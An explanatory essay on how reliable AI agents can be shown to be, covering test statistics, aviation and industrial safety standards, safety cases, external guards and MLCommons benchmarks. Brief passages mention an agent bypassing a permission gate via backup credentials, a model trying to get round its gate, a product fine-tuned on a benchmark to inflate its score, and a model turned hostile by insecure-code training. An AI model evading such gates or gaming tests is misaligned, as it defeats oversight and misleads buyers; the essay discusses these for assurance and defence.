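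Breaking the figures down by city quickly removes this advantage. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta. Even a record of no such crashes there would be weak evidence that Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers, who would have about a 30% chance of the same record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, had the same problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

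### When 5,000 tests are worth 463

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but AI tests rarely are. An assessor who needs 5,000 scenarios will probably write 100 templates, such as "the user asks for a tidy-up during a code freeze", and have software produce 50 variations of each by changing names, dates and wording. If the agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the other 49 correctly too, so they add less information than 49 new situations would.

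Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of tests, m is the number of variations per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 tests give as much information as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 463, independent tests.

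| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Failure rate that a clean run rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | Above 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 1,449 | Above 0.21% |
| 0.2 | 463 | Above 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 196 | Above 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | Above 3% |

Ignoring a correlation of 0.2 would make the evidence look more than ten times as strong as it is. Adding variations hardly helps, because at this correlation 100 templates can never be equivalent to more than 500 independent tests, however many variations each has. Writing 1,000 templates with five variations each would also produce 5,000 tests, but these would be equivalent to about 2,778 independent ones. The money is therefore better spent on people who can think of new situations than on software that rewords old ones.

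When every test passes, the formula is only a rough guide, and the results contain no information about the correlation. An assessor would have to estimate the correlation from a weaker version of the agent that failed some of the tests, or assume the worst and count each template as one test.

An assessor learns less about other tasks from five runs of one task than from five different tasks. According to Princeton, NIST's 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations separates the randomness of a model's answers to a given item from the variation that would come from drawing a different set of items. More runs reduce only the first. To estimate the second, a tester has to treat the items as a sample from some larger population. If the benchmark's designers chose items because they were easy to score, the calculated margin of error may be small, but it won't apply to the harder work they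 left out. According to the draft, the analysis also may not account for differences in prompt format or task conditions.

### Drawing tests as real use draws them

Even 2,995 independent tests can give a wrong result if their mix of work differs from the mix the agent will receive in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose an alert-triage agent mishandles 0.1% of alerts about structuring and 2% of alerts about the rapid movement of funds. At a bank where 90% of alerts concern structuring and the rest concern rapid movement, it mishandles 0.29% of all alerts. At a bank where the split is 60% to 40%, the same agent mishandles 0.86%, about three times as many.

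Littlewood and Strigini required test cases that statistically represent operational use, and noted that there was no way to predict reliability in one environment from a figure measured in another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this problem in language models that answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pass the question on. Researchers set the thresholds on one collection of questions, aiming for at most 20% wrong answers, and then used them on another. All five models missed the target, by between 1 and 31 percentage points. Llama 3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

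A tester can match the profile by drawing test cases at random from the customer's own records. This works poorly for a new product, which has no records, and when people change their behaviour once the agent is in use. People ask an agent for things they would never have asked a clerk, and money launderers will look for the patterns the agent misses.

Assessors also have good reasons to depart from the profile. Dangerous situations may make up one case in 10,000, and a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. An assessor can over-sample them and then weight the results by how often each situation occurs. The result then depends as much on the weights as on the tests, so a certificate should state both. The same caution applies to self-driving cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their record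 is little evidence of how they would perform on rural highways.

### Certificates for a stated distribution of prompts

One honest response is to limit the claim to a distribution that the assessor can define exactly. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have developed this approach in a series of certifiers with names such as QuaCer and LLMCert. The tester writes down a procedure for generating prompts, draws a number of them independently, counts the acceptable responses, and calculates limits on the true rate using the Clopper–Pearson method. (The failure-free formula above is the simplest case of this method, which works for any number of failures.)

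Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created Lumos, a programming language for writing such procedures. Earlier certifiers had covered fairness, reading comprehension, harmful conversations and the choice of tools, but each needed its own code. In Lumos, the tester represents situations as a graph, for example by linking related harmful questions, and the program draws random paths through it to make conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to show that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave wrong or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

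Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested an agent choosing tools from a catalogue that outsiders can add to. In each of 1,000 trials, another model added misleading tools over ten rounds, some with labels such as "v2" or "[official]" but no working function. The agent passed a trial only if it chose a suitable tool in every round. On the hardest tests, Yeon and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that its success rate was at most about 20%.

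Both results certify weakness, which takes far fewer tests than certifying reliability. The same mathematics could support a favourable claim: 1,000 trials without a failure would put the success rate above 99.7%, but only for prompts from the same generator. The result depends largely on that generator. Yeon and colleagues designed theirs to react to the agent's previous choice, and they expected a generator that didn't react to find hardly any more failures than the ordinary catalogue. Their 20% limit therefore applies to a catalogue with a persistent and clever publisher of bad tools, and nobody knows how many real catalogues have one.

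A certifier could still honestly quote 0.06% for the 100 templates. If a program picks a template at random for each of 5,000 tests, the draws are independent and the limit is correct for that program. But every buyer will apply the result to situations outside the 100 templates, and the effective sample size matters there.

More computing power doesn't solve this problem. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports certifying a defence against altered versions of 50 harmful prompts, with a million samples for each. Those 50 million samples took about two weeks on eight high-end processors and covered only 50 prompts. The 99% confidence applied to each prompt separately, so the chance that all 50 limits held could have been much lower.

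### Giving credit for earlier evidence

An assessor usually has some evidence before new testing begins. For example, the agent's previous version may have worked for a year without serious trouble. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with new test results, but it normally requires the assessor to state how likely each possible failure rate is, and few people can justify those estimates.

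Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Suppose the certificate requires a failure rate below p = 1 in 1,000, and that before testing the assessor has a confidence of θ that the rate is no higher than ε = 1 in 10,000. The method then fills in the rest of the assessor's beliefs in the least favourable way. It places all the favourable belief exactly at 1 in 10,000, and all the remaining belief just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad agent has the best chance of a clean run. After n clean tests,

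$$\text{confidence that the agent meets the requirement} \ge \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

To reach 95%, an assessor who starts at 90% needs only 830 clean tests. One who starts at 70% needs 2,329, and one who starts at 50% needs 3,270, which is more than the ordinary formula requires. (The two kinds of confidence aren't quite the same thing, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the saving.)

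The initial confidence accounts for all of the saving, so the method is only as sound as the reasons for that confidence. If the 90% came from the vendor's sales team, 830 tests would be a poor safeguard, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would have a 44% chance of passing them all. A good record with earlier products gives limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful products this is 86%, but that figure applies only if somebody has established that all five met the target and that the sixth is similar to them. Replacing the underlying model might well make the sixth too different.

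### Extrapolating from the failures that do occur

Another way to make claims about rare failures is to measure more common ones and extend the trend. Reliability growth models do this for software by tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. Extending the trend suggested the program would become reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 bugs had been fixed. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held perfectly.

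Progress also tends to slow because testing finds the frequent bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after 40 failures in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that ratio was 70. They added that a fix can introduce a new fault, so an assessor can't assume that the repaired program is at least as good as the old one.

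The serious danger is that rare failures have different causes from common ones. Butler and Finelli gave the example of redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared flaw makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures by a factor of about 1,000.

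Similarly, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes, so they probably also have fewer fatal ones. This assumes that fatal crashes are mostly worse versions of the crashes Waymo avoids. A software fault that occurred only on unusual roads could cause deaths without first affecting the injury figures.

Extrapolation also requires some observed failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when sampling turns up no harmful output, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the rate of harmful output is zero. A run of 3,000 tasks without a failure can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails once in 5,000 tasks.

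### What a test budget can support

The cost of testing depends mainly on how long each task takes and who checks the result. The prices below are illustrative and assume an assessor who has $50,000 to spend and finds no failures.

| Kind of test | Cost per test | Number of tests | Failure rate that a clean run rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, scored by software | $0.50 | 100,000 | Above 0.003% |
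| Task of several steps on a copy of the system, scored by software | $10 | 5,000 | Above 0.06% |
| The same task, with an expert reading the record | $100 | 500 | Above 0.6% |
| Run of the whole system lasting several days | $2,000 | 25 | Above 11% |

These figures are best cases because they assume independent tests, accurate scoring and a realistic mix of work. If the 5,000 tests in the second row came from 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same template, they would rule out only failure rates above 0.65%. For most agents that carry out multi-step tasks, a commercial budget can therefore support claims of between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000. A claim of one in 10,000 is feasible for a narrow product with short tasks, if the assessor can draw about 30,000 cases from real records and software can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. A claim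 of one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure, which would cost $30 million at $10 each. Claims about tasks that last for days will be weak on almost any budget.

Whether this is good enough depends on the volume of work and the harm a failure does. If 800 banks each gave their agents 100 alerts a day, agents that only just met a limit of one failure in 1,000 would mishandle 80 alerts a day between them. That rate may be tolerable when the failure is a clumsy narrative that an analyst will correct, but not when the agent freezes an account by mistake.

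The same volume could also supply evidence too expensive for any laboratory to produce. If the banks had experts review a random 1% of the alerts, they would have 3,200 checked cases in four days, with the same mix of work that the agent receives in practice. The pooled result would apply to the banks as a group, but any one bank would have only four cases. The agent would also have to be in use already, so its customers would suffer the consequences of any failures the review found.

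When failures must be much rarer than this, reducing how much depends on the agent makes more sense. Littlewood and Strigini describe a UK nuclear guideline that barred safety cases from assuming critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. A plant that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A bank could do the same with payment caps that its agent can't override.

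## How other safety-critical industries certify what testing cannot prove

Proving a critical aircraft system safe by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which nobody has ever run. Regulators therefore also accept evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked the system, and about what stops a failure from becoming an accident. The safety record of the airliners they approve suggests that at least part of this approach works. Evidence about how people built a system is much less convincing when the system is a large AI model, but evidence about what contains its failures remains more convincing.

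### From a hazard to a line of code

Thrust reversers slow an airliner after landing by redirecting its engines' thrust forwards. In 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed in flight, and all 223 people on board died. Suppose a manufacturer now wants software to control when the reversers may open. Its engineers begin with a hazard assessment, which asks what would happen to the aircraft if the function failed, whatever the cause. Reversers that open in flight could destroy the aircraft, so the engineers classify this failure as catastrophic. The classification determines the development assurance level, from A to E, which sets how strictly the manufacturer must control and check its work. (The rules may allow a lower level if an independent mechanism also keeps the reversers shut.)

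The detailed requirements for software come from DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that American and European regulators accept. It sets objectives, and the developer must produce evidence of meeting each one.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Number of objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
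| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | No firm figure | D | 26 | No requirement |
| None | None | E | 0 | No requirement |

At level A, the developer writes down what the software must do and refines these requirements until a programmer can turn them directly into code. Each requirement must be linked to the code that implements it and to a test, and there can be no code without a requirement.

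The developer writes the tests from the requirements, then measures how much of the code they exercised (structural coverage). Suppose the code opens the thrust reversers only if the wheels are bearing weight, the throttles are at idle and the pilot has pulled the lever. Four tests can show that each condition affects the result by itself: one in which all three hold, and three in which exactly one doesn't. If some code never runs during testing, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

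None of this produces a failure rate. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply one and that safety engineers can't use levels as reliability figures. The limit of one in a billion applies to the whole failure condition. Engineers calculate how much random hardware faults contribute to that condition's probability, but for software they rely on the process.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical computing, explain that the process gives engineers grounds for believing that the software contains no serious faults. Conservative Bayesian inference needs this initial confidence. If engineers are 95% confident that no faults remain and then see n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about 10n more. A new type of aircraft might need 100,000 hours without a critical failure in its first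 year, when few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's flights then support confidence in the second, and so on. The engineer Philip Koopman has objected that such reasoning exposes early passengers to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but argue that the risk is tolerable if the initial confidence is sound.

The argument also depends on airlines reporting incidents and regulators acting on them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration eventually did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

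All this depends on written requirements, a design that people can trace, and a link between careful work and few faults. A large AI model weakens each of them. Developers often train a model because nobody can write down the rules for the job, and a programmer could not refine a requirement like "answer customers helpfully" into code. The design is also hard to trace. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard, points out that the machine develops the detailed design, which people can't directly understand or trace to what the aircraft needs.

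Structural coverage also becomes almost meaningless. A neural network performs much the same multiplications on every input, so a single prompt might execute nearly every statement in the program. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and no requirement accounts for any one of them.

The link between process and results may be the hardest to replace. Aviation has decades of experience with software built this way, although it is hard to say how much DO-178C itself has contributed to the results. AI developers have no comparable record. A team could follow its training procedure perfectly and still produce a model like the version of GPT-4o that gave hostile responses after training on insecure code.

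DO-178C's methods would, however, work well on the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that checks an agent's permissions or holds a payment for approval. People write that code from requirements, and it can be quite short.

### Safety integrity levels in industrial plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, does attach failure rates to its levels. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Summaries of the standard sometimes garble the bands, which are:

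| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a chemical reactor would burst from excess pressure once every ten years if nothing intervened, and the operator will tolerate one burst every 5,000 years. The emergency shutdown system must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most 0.2% of the times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

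Engineers can check such a figure for hardware by adding up the known failure rates of its parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 lists techniques for designing and checking it. The standard recommends more of these techniques, and more strongly, at higher levels. A SIL 2 label on software, again, mostly describes the methods used. The lists also advise against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

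The standard's treatment of a plant's ordinary control system is more useful for AI. Unless engineers developed that system as safety equipment, nobody may claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Separate safety functions must provide any further reduction in risk. An AI agent could take the control system's place, with a similar limit on the reliability anyone may claim for it.

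In a bank, the safety function might be software that blocks any payment over $1,000. The agent makes payments all day, so the hourly column applies. If the bank will accept one dangerous failure of the block in 50 years, that is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, which is within SIL 1. The calculation doesn't need the agent's own failure rate, because it assumes that harm will soon follow whenever the block is broken. Because the block is software, the bank would have to support that figure with careful design and review. Even a working block would not stop a payment of $900 to the wrong person.

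### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case requires a developer to explain why the product is safe, whereas a developer could follow a list of techniques without doing this. The safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports small claims, and these support larger ones, up to a claim about the whole system.

For the coding agent that must not run destructive commands on live data without approval, the vendor might argue that the agent can reach live data only through a gate, that the gate holds every destructive command until a person approves it, and that reviewers read the commands they approve. The evidence would include access settings, analysis and tests of the gate, and how often reviewers caught bad commands planted as a test. A critic would then look for something that defeats the argument, such as a backup service whose credentials would let the agent bypass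 the gate.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, applies this approach to self-driving vehicles. The developer must write a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessor must examine it. The standard sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles.

The standard also has extensive requirements for what Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators, measurements that warn when part of the argument may be wrong. For example, the claim that a car won't hit pedestrians might rest partly on the car staying at least a metre away from them. If one car keeps getting closer than that, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the developer has to revise the car or the argument. A bank could similarly track how many approvals its analysts give within five seconds.

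A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how specific the claims have to be. Uber's test car detected a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never determined where she was going. Uber would have had plenty of evidence that the car could detect people in the road, but it needed to show that the car could also keep track of them.

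People can also write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to identify such hazards, but a British inquiry found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which had undermined work on the safety case.

Safety cases transfer to AI more easily than DO-178C does because they don't prescribe how to build the system, but a well-constructed argument can still rest on very weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers who talk of existential risk, which would call for stronger assurance than aircraft software needs, but offer only testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and don't analyse how the harm would come about. A few thousand clean tests can't support a safety case's claim that a model will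 never try to get round its gate. The vendor would do better to show that the gate holds even if the model does try.

Vehicle regulators now use safety cases internationally. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require an audited safety management system, on-board data recording and continuous monitoring after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case.

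According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach avoids a fixed test that manufacturers can design for, as some did with emissions tests. It also requires regulators to make a difficult judgment, and authorities in two countries could disagree about the same safety case.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving, not driver assistance that needs a person's attention. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption. But countries that approve vehicles under UN regulations normally have six months to object to a new one, so the regulation may not yet be in force everywhere. China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the UN draft. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation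 FIA, describes the UN regulations as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### How closely to look

Accident statistics are little help in computer security, since an attacker will search for the one case that the tests missed. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, therefore separates the security claims made about a product from how thoroughly an evaluator checks them. A protection profile states the threats, assumptions and security functions for a type of product, such as a firewall. Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) set how thorough the checks are. At EAL1, the evaluator mainly tests the product's functions against their description. At EAL4, the evaluator also studies the design and source code. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a mathematical specification of the design and proofs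 about it.

A higher Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that evaluators examined a product's security claim more closely, but it doesn't make the claim stronger. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed and non-hostile users. A buyer who knew only the level would have learned almost nothing about how well Windows 2000 could withstand determined attackers on the internet.

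This separation would suit AI agents. Banks could agree on one profile for alert-triage agents that lists prohibited actions and states the assumptions about analysts. An assessor might only read the access settings at the lowest level, while a skilled team might spend weeks attacking the system at a higher one. The top levels could apply to a permission gate but not to the model behind it, because nobody can write a formal specification of what a large model has learned.

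### What aviation will accept from machine learning

Aviation is beginning with its less dangerous functions. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and it requires training to finish before the model enters service. The draft also stops at level C, so manufacturers can't use it for software that the hazard assessment places at level A or B, such as software with sole control of the reversers. The two organizations say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

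The first issue also excludes information security and human factors, and it leaves reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to a later issue. Developers of large language models generally use reinforcement learning, so the standard would not cover most of those models, even in a minor role.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about a chip design for machine learning, describes the process as W-shaped. Developers first design and validate the model, then implement and verify it on the hardware that will fly. The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This differs considerably from DO-178C, which treats an error in the code as a fault to remove. If some errors are acceptable, someone has to measure how many there are, and that measurement is subject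 to the statistical limits that process evidence was supposed to avoid.

The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such a standard would help manufacturers meet. EASA (2026) classifies AI by how it works with people. Level 0 AI gathers information with no link to a decision, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under their oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's first proposed specifications, published in November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA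 publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's account of its work in September 2026 mentioned only the first proposal. Its separate concept paper now extends to reinforcement learning and level 3, but this guidance is a draft, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. The agency still listed large language models as an emerging technology to discuss at its September conference.

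The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes any relaxation of requirements for AI. It argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that labelling a system "AI" doesn't justify less control or understanding of it.

According to EASA, a tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. An airline could therefore use an unqualified AI agent to propose maintenance schedules if a qualified program checked every schedule against the rules. The same principle would help a bank with payment limits, but not with financial-crime narratives, which are slow to check.

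### Containing a model nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust in the AI as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain volume of airspace. An AI system can fly it in any way, while a conventional navigation system monitors its position and takes over if the aircraft reaches the boundary. The safety argument concerns only the navigation and takeover systems.

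A self-driving car is much harder to guard in this way, because a guard needs the positions of other road users, and the best way to get them is with more AI. If the guard and the main system rely on the same picture of the road, neither will detect a pedestrian who is missing from it. A conventional emergency brake avoids this dependence but detects less and responds more crudely.

An office agent can be easier to guard than a car. A payment guard doesn't have to interpret camera images, because the bank's own records show the account balance, the approved payees and the total the agent has paid out that day. The guard needs protection against false or stale entries in those records, but this is a familiar engineering problem. It can't determine from the records whether the customer meant to pay this supplier today. It would need a person or another model to judge that, or to judge whether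 a report is fair or an email is deceptive.

Nuclear plants use a second safeguard without proving that it fails independently. An operational system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in if the reactor approaches unsafe conditions, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it if both fail. The plant's safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system mainly makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are expensive. A bank could use a second AI model in the same way, to catch doubtful payments before they reach a hard limit. If the second model missed the same payments as the first, the limit would trigger more often, but the maximum loss would stay the same.

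A safeguard also needs a safe state to put the system in. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and even stopping a car can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. An agent that halted after debiting one account and before crediting another would leave a customer short of money. Designers therefore have to define a safe state for each stage of a task, and assessors should interrupt the agent at points when stopping could cause harm, to check whether it reaches that state.

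People are less dependable safeguards than they seem, especially after a system changes. In 1989 an engine malfunctioned on a British Midland Boeing 737-400 and filled the cabin with smoke. From their experience of earlier 737s, the pilots took the smoke to mean that the right engine was faulty, and shut it down. But the new model's ventilation worked differently, and several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine. That engine later failed completely, and 47 people died. A reviewer who has learned how one version of an AI agent behaves could misread the next version in a similar way.

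### Do these methods fit only narrow systems?

Bloomfield and Rushby think assurance is feasible for some AI systems with a specific job, because developers can work out what could go wrong from the job and its setting. A medical-advice service, for instance, has no reason to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its designers can block them. A general-purpose model might end up doing any job, so its developer can't list the hazards in advance. They conclude that nobody can assure such a model without knowing its application, and they want its developer to provide a way for customers to connect their own guards.

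They also doubt that better models will solve the problem, because rare failures may come from a very large number of different faults. Suppose one product has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both products fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first product's developer will have seen practically all of its faults and can fix them. The second product's developer will have seen about 1% of its faults, and fixing those will barely improve the product.

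Many AI developers trust training and guardrails inside the model more than external guards. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that training and internal guardrails can help, but see no way to assure the benefit, because the guardrail and the behaviour it is supposed to restrain come from the same system. Their low opinion of language models rests partly on the contentious claim that these models contain no real representation of the world, though they allow that such representations may emerge in training. Their case for external guards doesn't depend on this claim, because even if a model represents the world very well, an assessor has no reliable way to check that representation.

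The restriction to narrow systems may also be less severe than it sounds, because a general-purpose model can do a narrow job. However, access settings must enforce the limits. If a bank has only instructed its alert-triage agent to stick to alerts, the assessor must again rely on testing whether the agent follows that instruction.

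## Benchmarks that compare vendors, and how their results mislead

A bank choosing among five vendors' alert-triage agents needs results it can compare, which five separate safety cases won't provide. Somebody has to give all five agents the same tasks and score them the same way. MLCommons has two programmes for this, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder for agents and AILuminate for chat models.

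### The maturity ladder

MLCommons began by asking companies and researchers what evidence they would need before launching an agent that could do a few simple things, such as order goods or refund a customer. McGregor and colleagues then proposed a ladder for rating a product separately on each task. An agent might reach a high level for retail returns and none for airline bookings.

| Level | What testers want to find out |
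|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Does existing research suggest that the agent may be able to do the task? |
| R1 Capable | Can it do the task in usual circumstances? |
| R2 Bounded | Does it stay within the tasks it supports? |
| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? |
| R3b Controlled | Does it follow the user's direction, and get consent before serious actions? |
| R3c Robust | Does it cope with unusual circumstances? |
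| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack and misuse? |
| R5 Reliable | Does it meet the remaining requirements, such as being predictable and explaining its actions? |

R0 relies on research benchmarks, which scientists build to measure or improve what models can do. The higher levels need product benchmarks, which help people judge how reliable a product is for a particular job. Researchers usually publish their tasks so that others can repeat the work, but vendors can then train on them. McGregor and colleagues therefore treat research results as one-sided evidence. An agent that fails a research benchmark for airline bookings isn't ready to book flights, but one that passes may only have exploited a quirk of the test.

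Their illustration uses invented products that order stock for a small shop. In the version on the MLCommons website, InventoryAI scores 95% on the research benchmark, just behind BodegaBot's 98%. But InventoryAI's developer had fine-tuned it on that benchmark. On the product benchmark, InventoryAI scores 54% and BodegaBot scores 90%.

Product benchmarks are expensive, so MLCommons would build one only when an agent has done well enough at the level below. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks that companies might give to agents. Building all seven higher tests for each would take 7,000 benchmarks. If research results look promising for only 50 tasks, and agents prove capable of ten of those, MLCommons would need at most 50 capability tests and 60 others.

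McGregor and colleagues reason that nobody will care whether an agent is bounded or secure if it can't do the job. This is sensible for a buyer who waits for the results, but many companies already use agents that would fail the capability test. Under the ladder's rules, these agents would never get a boundary test, even though an incompetent agent with write access to a customer database is a good candidate for one.

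The first results, from December 2025, cover four tasks. For airline bookings, retail orders and mobile-phone support, McGregor and colleagues measured how often the leading agents completed a task four times in a row. No agent did well enough on these three to justify a product benchmark. The fourth task, running a vending machine in a long simulation from Andon Labs, might justify one, but they wanted to study it further before deciding. They also knew of no existing benchmark rigorous enough for any level above R0.

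These were judgments, since the paper doesn't define "well enough" with a figure. It expresses the vending results as a percentage of a $10,000 profit, a target that McGregor and colleagues call arbitrary. The scores came from public leaderboards in late 2025, so they are a poor guide to today's agents. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a different scheme for grading agents, still listed the ladder as a V0.1 prototype, and no later version or results appeared to be public by late November 2026.

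### Grades for chat models

AILuminate is a more developed benchmark. The tester sends a chat model thousands of prompts covering twelve hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and other models judge whether each reply breaks the rules. MLCommons has published 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. *AILuminate* (2025) explains how the share of replies that break the rules becomes a grade.

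| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

The reference is the worse score of the two small, openly available models that do best on the test. All grades except Excellent are therefore relative. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies, a product that breaks them in 1.2% gets a Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.6%, the same product gets a Fair without having changed. Relative grading pushes vendors to improve, but a buyer who needs to know how often a product is likely to break the rules has to look up the underlying percentage.

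MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed 15 systems in September 2025, all from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two Mistral models got a Fair on their own and a Good with a filter on their output, so a grade applies to a particular configuration of a model. MLCommons' rules bar vendors from advertising a grade for a system whose instructions or safety features differ from those tested.

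The largest known source of error is the judge. Its developers tuned it to let few unsafe replies through, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the resulting margin of error can span several grades, but argues that the same bias affects the reference, which cancels much of the effect.

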